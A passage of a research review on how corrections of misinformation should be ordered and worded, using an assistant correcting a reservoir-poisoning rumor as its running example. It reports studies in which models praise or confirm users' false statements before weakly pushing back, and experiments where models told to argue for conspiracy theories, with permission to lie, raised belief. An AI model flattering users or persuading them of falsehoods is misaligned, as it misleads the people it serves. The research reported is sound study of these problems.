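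Other research suggests that a correction should not end on the myth. Kotz, Giese and König (2023), in *How to debunk misinformation?*, cite a small 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues in which texts that ended on the myth worked less well than sandwiches or myth-first texts, and a 2021 study with similar results. *One Dose Is Not Enough*, an experiment with the World Health Organization's COVID-19 myth-busting graphics, found that corrective information helped less when misinformation followed it, though that misinformation was a new claim rather than the end of a denial.

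In the fourth experiment, some students also read corrections that covered only myths, with no true statements about the same topic. They rated related facts as less true than students who had read nothing did, seemingly because they had concluded that most claims about the topic were false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warn that this may be an artifact of asking people to judge a closed set of related claims. But an assistant that denies five rumors in a row to a worried resident might have a similar effect, and including some true statements about the reservoir takes little effort.

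### Direct tests of the truth sandwich

In *Debunking nutrition myths*, König (2023) randomly assigned 302 people to read a truth sandwich about vitamin C, carbohydrates or spinach, or a general text about healthy eating. Readers of each sandwich agreed less with the myth it covered than the other participants did. The result shows that a truth sandwich is better than no correction, but König didn't compare it with corrections in any other order.

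Kotz and colleagues compared the truth sandwich with a myth-first text in a representative sample of 4,906 Germans. Each person read about 200 words on either COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. The two versions differed only in where the paragraph stating the myth appeared. Reading about a topic lowered agreement with its myths by 0.25 standard deviations for vaccines and 0.51 for modified food, but the order of the paragraphs made no significant difference. A headline phrased as a question worked almost exactly as well as a statement.

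About 1,226 people read each version on each topic, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly d = 0.11. The sandwich could still have a smaller advantage or disadvantage. Kotz and colleagues measured belief only right after reading, so their experiment can't show whether the effect of one order lasts longer.

Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025), in *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, compared the truth sandwich with another correction format. In two preregistered experiments with 1,046 participants in total, people rated their belief in false claims about cancer, read corrections of some of them and then rated the claims again. Both formats were highly effective, and there was consistent evidence of no difference between them, either immediately or, in the second experiment, after two weeks.

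The myth-first and sandwich versions in *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* differed only in order, so comparing them is a fair test of order. For the claim that city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking, the myth-first version stated the claim, called it false, and then said that pollution causes about 1 case in 10 and smoking about 9 in 10. The sandwich moved those figures to the top. Both versions ended with the same study. Turning a good myth-first correction into a sandwich therefore takes little rewriting.

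After two weeks, the corrections had lost some of their effect in both formats. Among the third of participants most sympathetic to alternative medicine, they still lowered belief in the claims but no longer improved answers to the indirect questions. With either order, the claims continued to influence this group's answers even though participants believed them less.

*Debunking Meat Myths Using the Truth Sandwich* (Seffen, Weingarten and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster decline in an experiment with German meat eaters. A truth sandwich lowered agreement with a myth straight after reading, but two weeks later the effect was no longer detectable, according to a summary from Universität Bonn. The evidence on order doesn't suggest that rearranging the same text would have made the effect last longer.

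### When the sandwich changed more than the order

Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Belief Correction*, got a result that looks worse for the sandwich. They worked with professional fact-checkers on five versions of an article about the false claim that the order in which people eat their food affects their weight. One version was a sandwich. The other four led with the claim and differed in whether they had a verdict label and in how false they called the claim. A sixth group read no fact-check. The 752 Dutch participants then rated the claim's credibility on a five-point scale.

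The sandwich did not lower the claim's credibility. One of the classic versions lowered it by 0.39 points, and another by 0.26, which just missed statistical significance. The other two had no significant effect. With about 125 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the sandwich.

Tulin and colleagues suggest that the sandwich did worse because its wording made it less clear that the claim was false. If so, a writer could fix this without changing the order by using a stronger verdict, such as "false" instead of "disputed". In the 2025 cancer texts, both formats included the words "this is false", and the sandwich worked as well as the alternative.

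*Beyond Belief Correction* found that readers rated the fact-checkers' intentions more positively for the sandwich than for three of the four classic versions. For instance, they were more likely to think the writers wanted to inform them. The differences were small, and trust in the fact-checkers did not change. The gentler verdict may also have caused this benefit, so a sandwich that plainly says "false" might lose it.

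### A trial that measured intentions

Most of these experiments measured belief, but *Different vaccination debunking interventions* (Morgan, Kornides and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people planned to get vaccinated. The researchers gave 892 American adults with concerns about vaccine safety either a myth-first, sandwich or fact-only message or no message, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests*.

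Among the 361 people with at least two doses, those who read the myth-first message had stronger intentions to get a booster than those who read nothing. The sandwich and fact-only messages made no significant difference. None of the messages affected the intentions of the 531 people with one dose or none, and none backfired.

The trial compared each message with no message, so it doesn't show that myth-first messages work better than sandwiches. One message can reach statistical significance while another narrowly misses it, even if the two hardly differ. With roughly 90 people in each group, chance could easily produce that pattern.

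The wording printed in Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) also shows that the fact-only message still repeated the claim in negated form. It left out the line labeled "myth" but said that there was no evidence of the vaccines causing fertility problems, and that the vaccine "doesn't cause infertility". The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a correction avoids the claim completely. It does offer some reassurance about myth-first messages, which many health communicators had feared would put people off vaccination.

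### The reservoir correction in three orders

Using the same sentences each time, an assistant could write the reservoir correction as a truth sandwich:

> The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve. The rumor that someone poisoned the water is false. The water passed its tests.

It could write a myth-first correction:

> The rumor that someone poisoned the water is false. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve. The water passed its tests.

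Or it could write a fact-only correction:

> The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve. The water passed its tests.

The experiments give little reason to expect the sandwich to lower belief more or less than the myth-first version. The fact-only version might do as well if the resident connects it to the rumor. In the 2021 experiments, the fact-only statements directly contradicted the myths, such as "alcohol disturbs sleep" for the myth "alcohol promotes sleep". A sentence about a valve doesn't contradict a rumor about poison, so the resident has to work out how the two are related.

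There are still arguments for the sandwich, but they rest on reasoning rather than findings. One is that some people stop reading early. A resident who reads only the first sentence learns about the valve from the sandwich, but only that there is a rumor about poison from the myth-first version. The same thing happens when a phone notification shows only the start of a reply, or when someone copies the opening line into a group chat. These experiments asked people to read short texts to the end, so they could easily have missed this advantage.

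The argument is weaker than it looks, because a myth-first correction can put the verdict in its first sentence:

> No, nobody poisoned the water. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests.

This reply opens with the denial, so a reader who stops after the first sentence has still seen it. That order also suits a resident who asked whether the water was poisoned, because they get a yes or no before reading about the valve. If the resident asked only why the reservoir is empty, the valve is the answer and belongs at the start. If the assistant also mentions the rumor in that case, the reply becomes a truth sandwich, even if the assistant didn't plan one.

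Choosing the opening based on what the user asked seems more sensible than using one order for every correction. An assistant that has explained the valve and the tests would do better to end with the test results than to add "so the story about the poison is just a rumor."

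## How assistants word corrections now and what readers take from them

A correction can only work if the reader notices it. Most experiments so far made corrections easy to notice by putting a label beside the claim or giving people a few sentences they had to read. An assistant's reply may run to several screens, and the user may be searching it for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack*, published in October 2026, examined how models word corrections in such replies, then tested what readers took from them.

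### Exam statements and three kinds of request

The researchers took false statements from a multilingual benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as medicine, history and physics. A question like "Beijing is the capital of ...", with four possible endings, gives one true statement and three false ones. They used 179 questions, each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, which gave 2,685 false statements.

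They put these statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of request. In one, the user asked whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam wanted search terms or resources related to it. In the third, a professor wanted academic papers about it. The students and professors never asked whether the statement was true, and some said it came from a textbook, a friend or their own research. A resident who wants help with a letter of complaint about the poisoned reservoir is in much the same position.

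The researchers then looked for four types of phrase in the replies. The reservoir examples here are invented.

| Phrase type | Example from the study | Reservoir version |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" | "The poisoning story is false." |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" | "Others have questioned the poisoning story." |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" | "That is an important observation." |
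| Confirmation | "validates your finding" | "Local reports support what you heard." |

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did the labeling. To check it, two native speakers of each language labeled 200 lines. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two speakers' agreement with each other was at least 0.80 in every language, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English. Indirect pushback was the hardest type for the model to recognize, so the figures for it are the least certain.

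The exam material was too technical for the annotators to label everything. They gave up marking where a reply restated the false claim, so the study can't show how often models repeat a claim in order to deny it. They also couldn't reliably mark facts that contradicted the claim unless a phrase pointed out the contradiction. A correction that only stated the fact, such as telling the resident about the valve and nothing else, would therefore count as no pushback.

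### How models dispute a false statement

Models pushed back in 65.3 percent of their replies to students and professors. Some of the other replies may have contained fact-only corrections, but most models also pushed back more often when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. They evidently failed to use some of what they knew. They were also less likely to dispute a statement that the user attributed to a textbook than one from a friend. (Making the model begin its output with "Wait a minute" increased pushback, though sometimes against true statements too.)

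In 29.4 percent of all replies to students and professors, the model both disputed the statement and praised or confirmed it, and in about another 36 percent it only disputed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did both in 60.1 percent of its replies. When models did both, most usually put the praise or confirmation first. A resident might read that the poisoning is "an important issue" well before learning that the water passed its tests.

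Some replies affirmed the user again after the correction. This is the opposite of a truth sandwich, because the correction is in the middle. The researchers cite studies of feedback at work and in education which suggest that such compliment sandwiches do little good, but nobody has established how well they work in a chat.

Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of them pushed back only indirectly. The researchers link this to cultures where people tend to communicate less directly. That explanation is less convincing for praise, because Hindi replies contained the most praise for five of the seven models, although earlier research describes praise as relatively restrained in South Asia.

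The replies averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. A reader who skipped those lines, about 5 percent of the reply, would miss all of the pushback. Few of these replies can have met the 2020 handbook's standard for readers who skim.

Assistants give plainer answers when users ask for a verdict. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied how Grok answered X users who asked questions such as "is this true" about other people's posts in January and February 2026. Grok called 40.0 percent of the 24,439 posts true and 37.9 percent false. It gave a mixed verdict on 20.0 percent and declined to judge 2.1 percent. A model coded these answers and labeled more of them mixed than two human coders did, so the real share of mixed verdicts may be below one in five.

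### What 300 readers took from the replies

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested the replies on 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It left out Hindi and Yoruba because models do not consistently write natural-sounding replies in those languages.

Participants thought they were judging the quality of an AI's suggestions. They read a false statement and rated its accuracy on a five-point scale, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". They then saw the statement again, above a model's reply to a student, and picked the three best search terms in the reply. They rated how clear and helpful the reply was, then rated the statement's accuracy again. Each person did this for five statements on different subjects, and learned only at the end that all five were false.

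The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of reply:

- explicit refutation, with no affirmation
- indirect pushback, with no affirmation
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation only

Participants read real replies from the first part of the study instead of newly written ones. None of the replies were very long, and the phrases that defined each group appeared in the first fifth of the text. This made corrections easier for participants to find than they would be for many users.

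Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. English speakers rated a statement somewhat or very inaccurate 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit refutation, compared with 28.7 percent after indirect pushback. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8 and 28.6 percent. Even after an explicit refutation, both groups rated the false statements inaccurate less than half the time.

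The researchers didn't ask readers whether they had seen the correction, so the experiment doesn't establish that half of them missed it. Some may have noticed it and remained unsure, since the topics were technical and the researchers had deliberately picked statements that at least one model had failed to dispute even when asked directly. But some readers probably did miss the correction, because their task was to search for useful terms, which they could do without considering whether the statement was true.

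The experiment also does not isolate the effect of direct wording. The explicit replies had to contain several refuting phrases and could also contain indirect pushback, while the indirect replies had pushback in no more than two lines. Some of the advantage of explicit refutation may therefore come from disputing the claim more often. The safest conclusion is that saying plainly and more than once that a claim is false works better than hinting at it once or twice.

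Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly significantly changed beliefs. Readers who are used to indirect criticism may have understood the hint, but that wouldn't explain why plain refutation failed. The Chinese speakers also had more education on average, saw a different set of five statements, and got their instructions in English, as everyone did. Only about 25 people read each kind of reply in each language, so the result could also be due to chance. This is too little evidence to justify telling an assistant to affirm a false rumor before correcting it when it replies in Chinese.

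Exam statements differ from rumors in ways that could make them easier or harder to correct. People rarely have a personal stake in a false statement about statistics, so they might give it up more easily than a rumor about their drinking water. But they also have little everyday knowledge to judge the correction by, whereas most people can understand that a town would drain a reservoir to replace a valve. The participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to read carefully that ordinary users lack. They gave their second rating straight after the reply, so the experiment didn't measure what they believed a week later.

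The experiment offers some reassurance about repeating false statements inside replies, although it did not measure that repetition. Every participant saw each false statement twice outside the reply, so those showings can't explain the differences between groups. Explicit refutations may well restate the claim more often than hints do, but if they did here, the extra repetition did not stop them from working best in English and German.

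### Unclear and mistaken verdicts

A short reply makes the verdict easier to find, but the verdict can still be vague or wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how such verdicts affect readers. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them false, to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some participants saw an assessment by ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline, and a control group saw none.

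ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and expressing uncertainty about the other 13. Calling true headlines false lowered people's belief in those four by 12.75 percentage points compared with the control group. Expressing uncertainty about false headlines raised belief in those two by 9.12 points.

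When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote "It is possible that" something had happened, then added that it had no information either way. This wording gives readers a reason to believe the headline and no reason to doubt it. But the increase in belief depends on only two headlines, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 16 points. The result is a reason to be wary of this style of hedging, but not a reliable estimate of how expressing uncertainty affects belief in general.

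When ChatGPT correctly judged a headline false, participants' belief in it did not fall significantly. DeVerna and colleagues also tested fact checks by people, which opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is False". These helped participants tell true headlines from false ones, but mostly by making them believe more of the true ones. The researchers collected the data on human fact checks a year after the rest, at reviewers' request, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

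A newer model had more effect. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, asked the chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot's first reply about each headline began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and almost all of these replies were under 300 words. The table gives the average change in trust.

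| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | "True" (mistaken) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | "False" (mistaken) | −0.96 | −1.02 |

The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the change could come from people reconsidering on their own. That can't be the main explanation, because trust in false headlines fell after "False" and rose after "True". Trust fell after the denial even though the headline stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers had also given the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, which made no reliable difference to how well they reduced trust in false headlines.

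The two studies found opposite effects for uncertain verdicts on false headlines. ChatGPT's unsure replies raised belief, while "Unverifiable" lowered trust. A likely reason is that "Unverifiable" at the start of a reply sounds like a warning, whereas "It is possible that" sounds like partial agreement. The studies also used different headlines and questions, so wording may not fully explain the difference. The drop in trust is of limited value, since "Unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment.

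A mistaken "False" verdict lowered a true headline's rating by about one point on the five-point scale, slightly more than a correct one lowered a false headline's. Such mistakes would matter because people often question things that are true. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated as true 51.4 percent of the posts on which it gave a plain verdict. An assistant should therefore open a reply with "false" only when it has the evidence for it.

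### Repeating a rumor as true

Audits of how assistants handle news often report that the assistants "repeated" false claims, meaning that they presented the claims as true. In these audits, a reply that states a claim in order to deny it counts as a success. For example, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 20 percent of their replies, debunked them in 75 percent and gave no answer in 5 percent.

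A month later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims in 35 percent of replies, up from 18 percent in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of replies that gave no answer fell from 31 percent to zero. If all the remaining replies were debunks, as in the July figures, debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent.

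The figures also vary too much from month to month to show a clear trend. The combined rate of repeated claims and non-answers was 40 percent in June 2025, 25 percent in July and 35 percent in August. By January 2026, 11 chatbots were repeating false claims in more than 28 percent of replies, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten claims, so one unusually difficult claim could noticeably change the result.

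Whether an assistant presents a rumor as true depends partly on what information it can find. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, suggest that chatbots can refer to Kremlin disinformation because credible information on the subject is lacking, not because a foreign government has manipulated them. Better wording would not fix this, since an assistant has to know that a claim is false before it can deny it.

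An audit by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard comes closer to measuring whether a reader would notice the denial. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they put 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026. The questions concerned false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half were neutral ("did this happen?") and half took the story for granted ("why did this happen?"). NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it met three conditions:

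- It opened with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenged the false assumption.
- It accurately analyzed the claim or its sources somewhere in the body.
- It reached the correct conclusion.

On average, the chatbots met all three conditions about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake. The chatbots did better than the exam study would suggest, perhaps because they could search the web and were asked whether or why something had happened. A student asking for search terms gives a model less reason to discuss whether a statement is true.

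NPR classed a reply as "muddled" if it met only some of the conditions. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. No such report existed, and the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said in the sixth paragraph of its reply, and again at the end, that it could not find official confirmation. Few of the readers who got that far would take this as a denial.

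### Which failure costs more

An assistant that denies a rumor can fail by making the rumor more familiar when it states it, or by wording or placing the denial so that the reader misses it. None of these experiments varied both in the same reply, but Nibat and colleagues' first study allows a rough comparison. On its four-point scale, seeing a false story again without a label raised belief by 0.16, and adding a "false" label lowered it by 0.59.

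Suppose that a share s of readers take in the denial and the rest notice only the rumor. The average change in belief is then

0.16 − 0.59 × s.

Belief falls by 0.43 points if everyone takes in the denial and by about 0.14 if half do. The denial raises belief overall only if fewer than about 27 percent of readers take it in. Removing the repetition of the rumor would lower belief about as much as getting the denial across to another 27 percent of readers. If half of readers currently miss the denial, belief is about 0.30 points higher than if everyone took it in, nearly twice the increase caused by the repetition.

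This calculation assumes that everyone in Nibat and colleagues' study noticed the label beside a short story, and that a denial in a long reply would work as well as that label once someone noticed it. It also counts the full harm of repetition for every reader. A user who has just typed the rumor probably gains less familiarity from seeing it again, so for them a missed denial outweighs repetition by even more than calculated.

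The share of readers who miss a denial is the least certain number. In the exam study, readers did not rate the statement as inaccurate more than half of the time after an explicit refutation, and about 71 percent of the time after indirect pushback. Those figures include people who noticed the correction but remained unsure, so they probably overstate how many missed it. Even so, the evidence suggests that missed and weakly worded denials are a larger problem than repetition, though it is stronger for English and German than for Chinese.

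When a resident asks for help with a letter about the poisoning, the assistant could therefore begin with the correction:

> The poisoning story is false. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests. I've rewritten the letter to ask why residents got no notice.

This states the rumor once and puts the verdict where the resident is most likely to see it. It also changes the letter, so a resident who skips the opening and copies the text will not send the accusation to the council.

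## Correcting a rumor over several turns and while facts are still emerging

A resident who reads "The poisoning story is false" at the top of a reply may still not believe it, but can write back to say why, and the assistant can then answer that reason. Researchers have tested such exchanges mostly on conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. The reservoir rumor becomes a conspiracy theory if someone adds that the council is hiding the poison.

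### How a debunking dialogue works

Most of these experiments copy the design of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024):

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and their evidence for it.
2. A model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, condenses the description into a short statement.
3. The participant rates the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
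4. The model, which has the participant's reasons and rating, argues against the theory for three rounds. People in a control group talk with it about something unrelated.
5. The participant rates the same statement again.

The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief by about 20 percent among 2,190 believers in two experiments. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months, average belief had not risen again, which is unusual for a correction. Nobody has corrected the same claims with a dialogue in one group and a short text in another and followed both groups for two months, so it is unclear whether the conversation, the tailoring or the amount of evidence explains this result.

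*Science*, which published the paper, has since warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers in its main analyses instead of 2,190, and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20 percent. Brendan Nyhan, who reported the 2010 backfire over Iraq's weapons, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.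 Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that dialogues also reduce belief in theories that have circulated for centuries. The main finding looks sound, though some of the original figures may be slightly off.

### Repeating the claim throughout

Participants in these experiments write down the false claim, read the model's summary of it, read three replies about it and then read the summary again. If restating a claim did serious damage, their belief in it should have risen or at least held steady.

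This is only indirect evidence about wording, because no group got replies that avoided the claim. The experiments measure the combined effect of repetition and extensive counterevidence. If repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations, the average for the illusory truth effect, that would be 5 to 6 points in a later experiment with the same design. The net fall of 13 points could easily conceal an increase of that size. The actual increase was probably much smaller, because these people already knew the claim. For the same reason, the dialogues provide almost no evidence about people who first hear of a rumor from an assistant.

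### Which parts of the dialogue matter

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the dialogue at a time to find out which ones are needed to reduce belief. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants in eight groups. Two of the groups tested only whether the way the researchers measured belief affected the results, and it made no detectable difference. The table gives the average fall in belief in the other six.

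| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participant expects a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant knows the model will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly worse than the standard one. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so the results don't show that short replies work best. Every version tested was also far longer than three sentences about a valve. Even the "short" replies came to 588 words per conversation, or roughly 200 per turn, compared with 1,226 words per conversation in the standard version.

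The version without evidence is the closest thing here to a test of wording. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. In effect it gave a long, warm retraction, while the standard version gave a refutation. The retraction achieved about a third as much, and even that may be generous. This experiment had no control group, and in the next one belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about something else. (The 2025 preprint of *Just the facts* described the version without evidence as having no effect.)

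The second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, tested whether reducing belief requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message that the model wrote for that participant. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent.

The model had read the participant's reasons before it wrote the single message, so much of the value of a conversation may come from finding out why someone believes a claim. An assistant that already knows can put its best evidence in the first reply. Saving evidence for later turns is risky because the user may leave. About 5 percent of people in the dialogue group dropped out before the second rating, compared with under 1 percent of those who got one message. Both groups were taking part in a study, whereas ordinary users can close the chat whenever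 they like.

If the resident replies that the town must be hiding something because the workers wore masks, the assistant should explain the masks or admit that it doesn't know why the workers wore them. Repeating the facts about the valve and the test results wouldn't address the resident's new argument. The assistant also doesn't need to repeat the poisoning rumor.

Participants who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their minds less in the second experiment. A weak first reply might therefore make the next one less effective, although these people may just have been harder to persuade.

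### Who seems to be speaking

Nibat and colleagues' labels came from outside fact-checkers, so it was unclear whether an assistant speaking for itself would have enough authority. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, is somewhat reassuring. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, but everyone talked to a model. The conversations lasted two rounds, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Participants' confidence in the false beliefs fell, and the drop did not differ significantly between those told they were talking to an AI and those told they were talking to an expert.

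Trust in AI still makes some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. But even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group did.

### Judging the next rumor

Giving up one false belief does not necessarily make a user better at spotting others. In the first of the 2024 experiments, dialogues about one conspiracy theory also lowered average belief in 15 others by about 3 points. The drop could reflect better judgment, or just more doubt about anything that sounds like a conspiracy.

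In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. They discussed some of the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent on average with the chatbot's help. But their accuracy alone was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at recognizing fakes.

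Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. The gain may also be somewhat larger than users would see in everyday life, because the researchers first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. The safest reading is that talking through individual stories did not teach people to judge new ones. To help the resident cope with next month's rumor, an assistant would have to do more than correct this one, and it is not clear what.

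### Rumors about events that are still unfolding

The model in the 2024 experiments could draw on decades of evidence about the moon landing or the death of John F. Kennedy, but an assistant may have almost no evidence on the day a rumor starts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments run soon after major events. One took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the shooting. The other took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042.

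Half the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a Gemini model. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information with sources, and the other quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Both shootings happened after the models were trained, so the researchers supplied the known facts in the instructions. The table shows how much more the dialogue lowered participants' belief in their own theories than each alternative did.

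| Event | Compared with the fact list | Compared with cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting | 5.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Kirk assassination | 6.5 points | 7.5 points |

The lists lowered belief by only about 1 point more than an argument about pets did.

The lists gave details such as the suspect's age and the gunman's position, but neither mentioned the theory that the shooting was staged or that other people had planned it. They were fact-only corrections, so the dialogue's advantage may come from addressing the theory directly rather than from the back-and-forth. The single-message result also supports this explanation.

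The result for the Trump shooting is also less secure. Thirty-two people quit the debunking dialogue, compared with three who quit the conversation about pets and none who quit the list. The researchers cautiously assumed that those who quit had not changed their minds, but under harsher assumptions, the dialogue may have had no advantage over the list. The Kirk result holds up under the same check.

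Costello and colleagues also had a model classify every sentence the chatbots wrote, to see how they argued when they had little evidence. In conversations about the shooting at Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the share of sentences using facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about old conspiracy theories. The shares were higher for sentences urging caution about unknowns (by 7.2 points), recommending credible sources (6.2 points) and asking open questions (5.2 points). More was known about Kirk's killer, and in conversations about that shooting the chatbots argued much as they did about old theories, with somewhat more about the harm that conspiracy theories do.

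The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the caution may not have caused the drop in belief. They suggest that new beliefs may be easier to change because people are not yet committed to them, and because the evidence for a new conspiracy theory is usually as limited as the evidence against it.

Lower belief was not always an improvement. Participants also rated whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind each shooting, and the dialogues lowered these ratings by more than 7 points compared with the conversation about pets. But some suspicion was reasonable, because the gunman's motive in the Trump case was unknown and investigators were still looking into the security failures. A model instructed to persuade people out of a theory may also talk them out of sensible doubts. Informing worked about as well as persuading for older theories, so it seems the better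 goal while the facts are still coming in.

#### Weeks later

The follow-ups covered later events, so they can't show whether the original corrections lasted. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about this second case, those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth, compared with the other participants.

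The Kirk follow-up was larger and less encouraging. The researchers asked 872 returning participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were no less inclined to believe in a conspiracy about it. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. Debunking one rumor therefore gives people at most a little protection against the next, and possibly none.

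#### A model that denied the event

In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Its training had ended before his death, but its instructions described the killing and it could search the web. This kind of mistake is alarming in an assistant that corrects fresh rumors, because an event missing from its training can look exactly like a hoax. Before denying that a recent event happened, an assistant needs to check current reports and trust them over its memory.

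### The same skill can spread falsehoods

A model that can argue people out of a false belief might also be able to argue them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told the model to argue against or for it, with permission to lie.

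Ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when it argued in favor. A version without the usual safeguards gave similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it, so a user's approval is poor evidence that an assistant told the truth.

After the experiment, participants who had heard the case for the theory had a debriefing conversation, in which they learned that the model had misled them and it rebutted its earlier false claims. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. This is another sign that a correction can overcome a good deal of repetition, since participants had just spent a whole conversation on the claim. But they gave their final ratings immediately, and they knew that their source had misled them,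 which people who hear a rumor from a neighbor rarely learn from the neighbor.

Telling the model to use only accurate information reduced its power to mislead. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Newer models differed widely. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was meant to mislead. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

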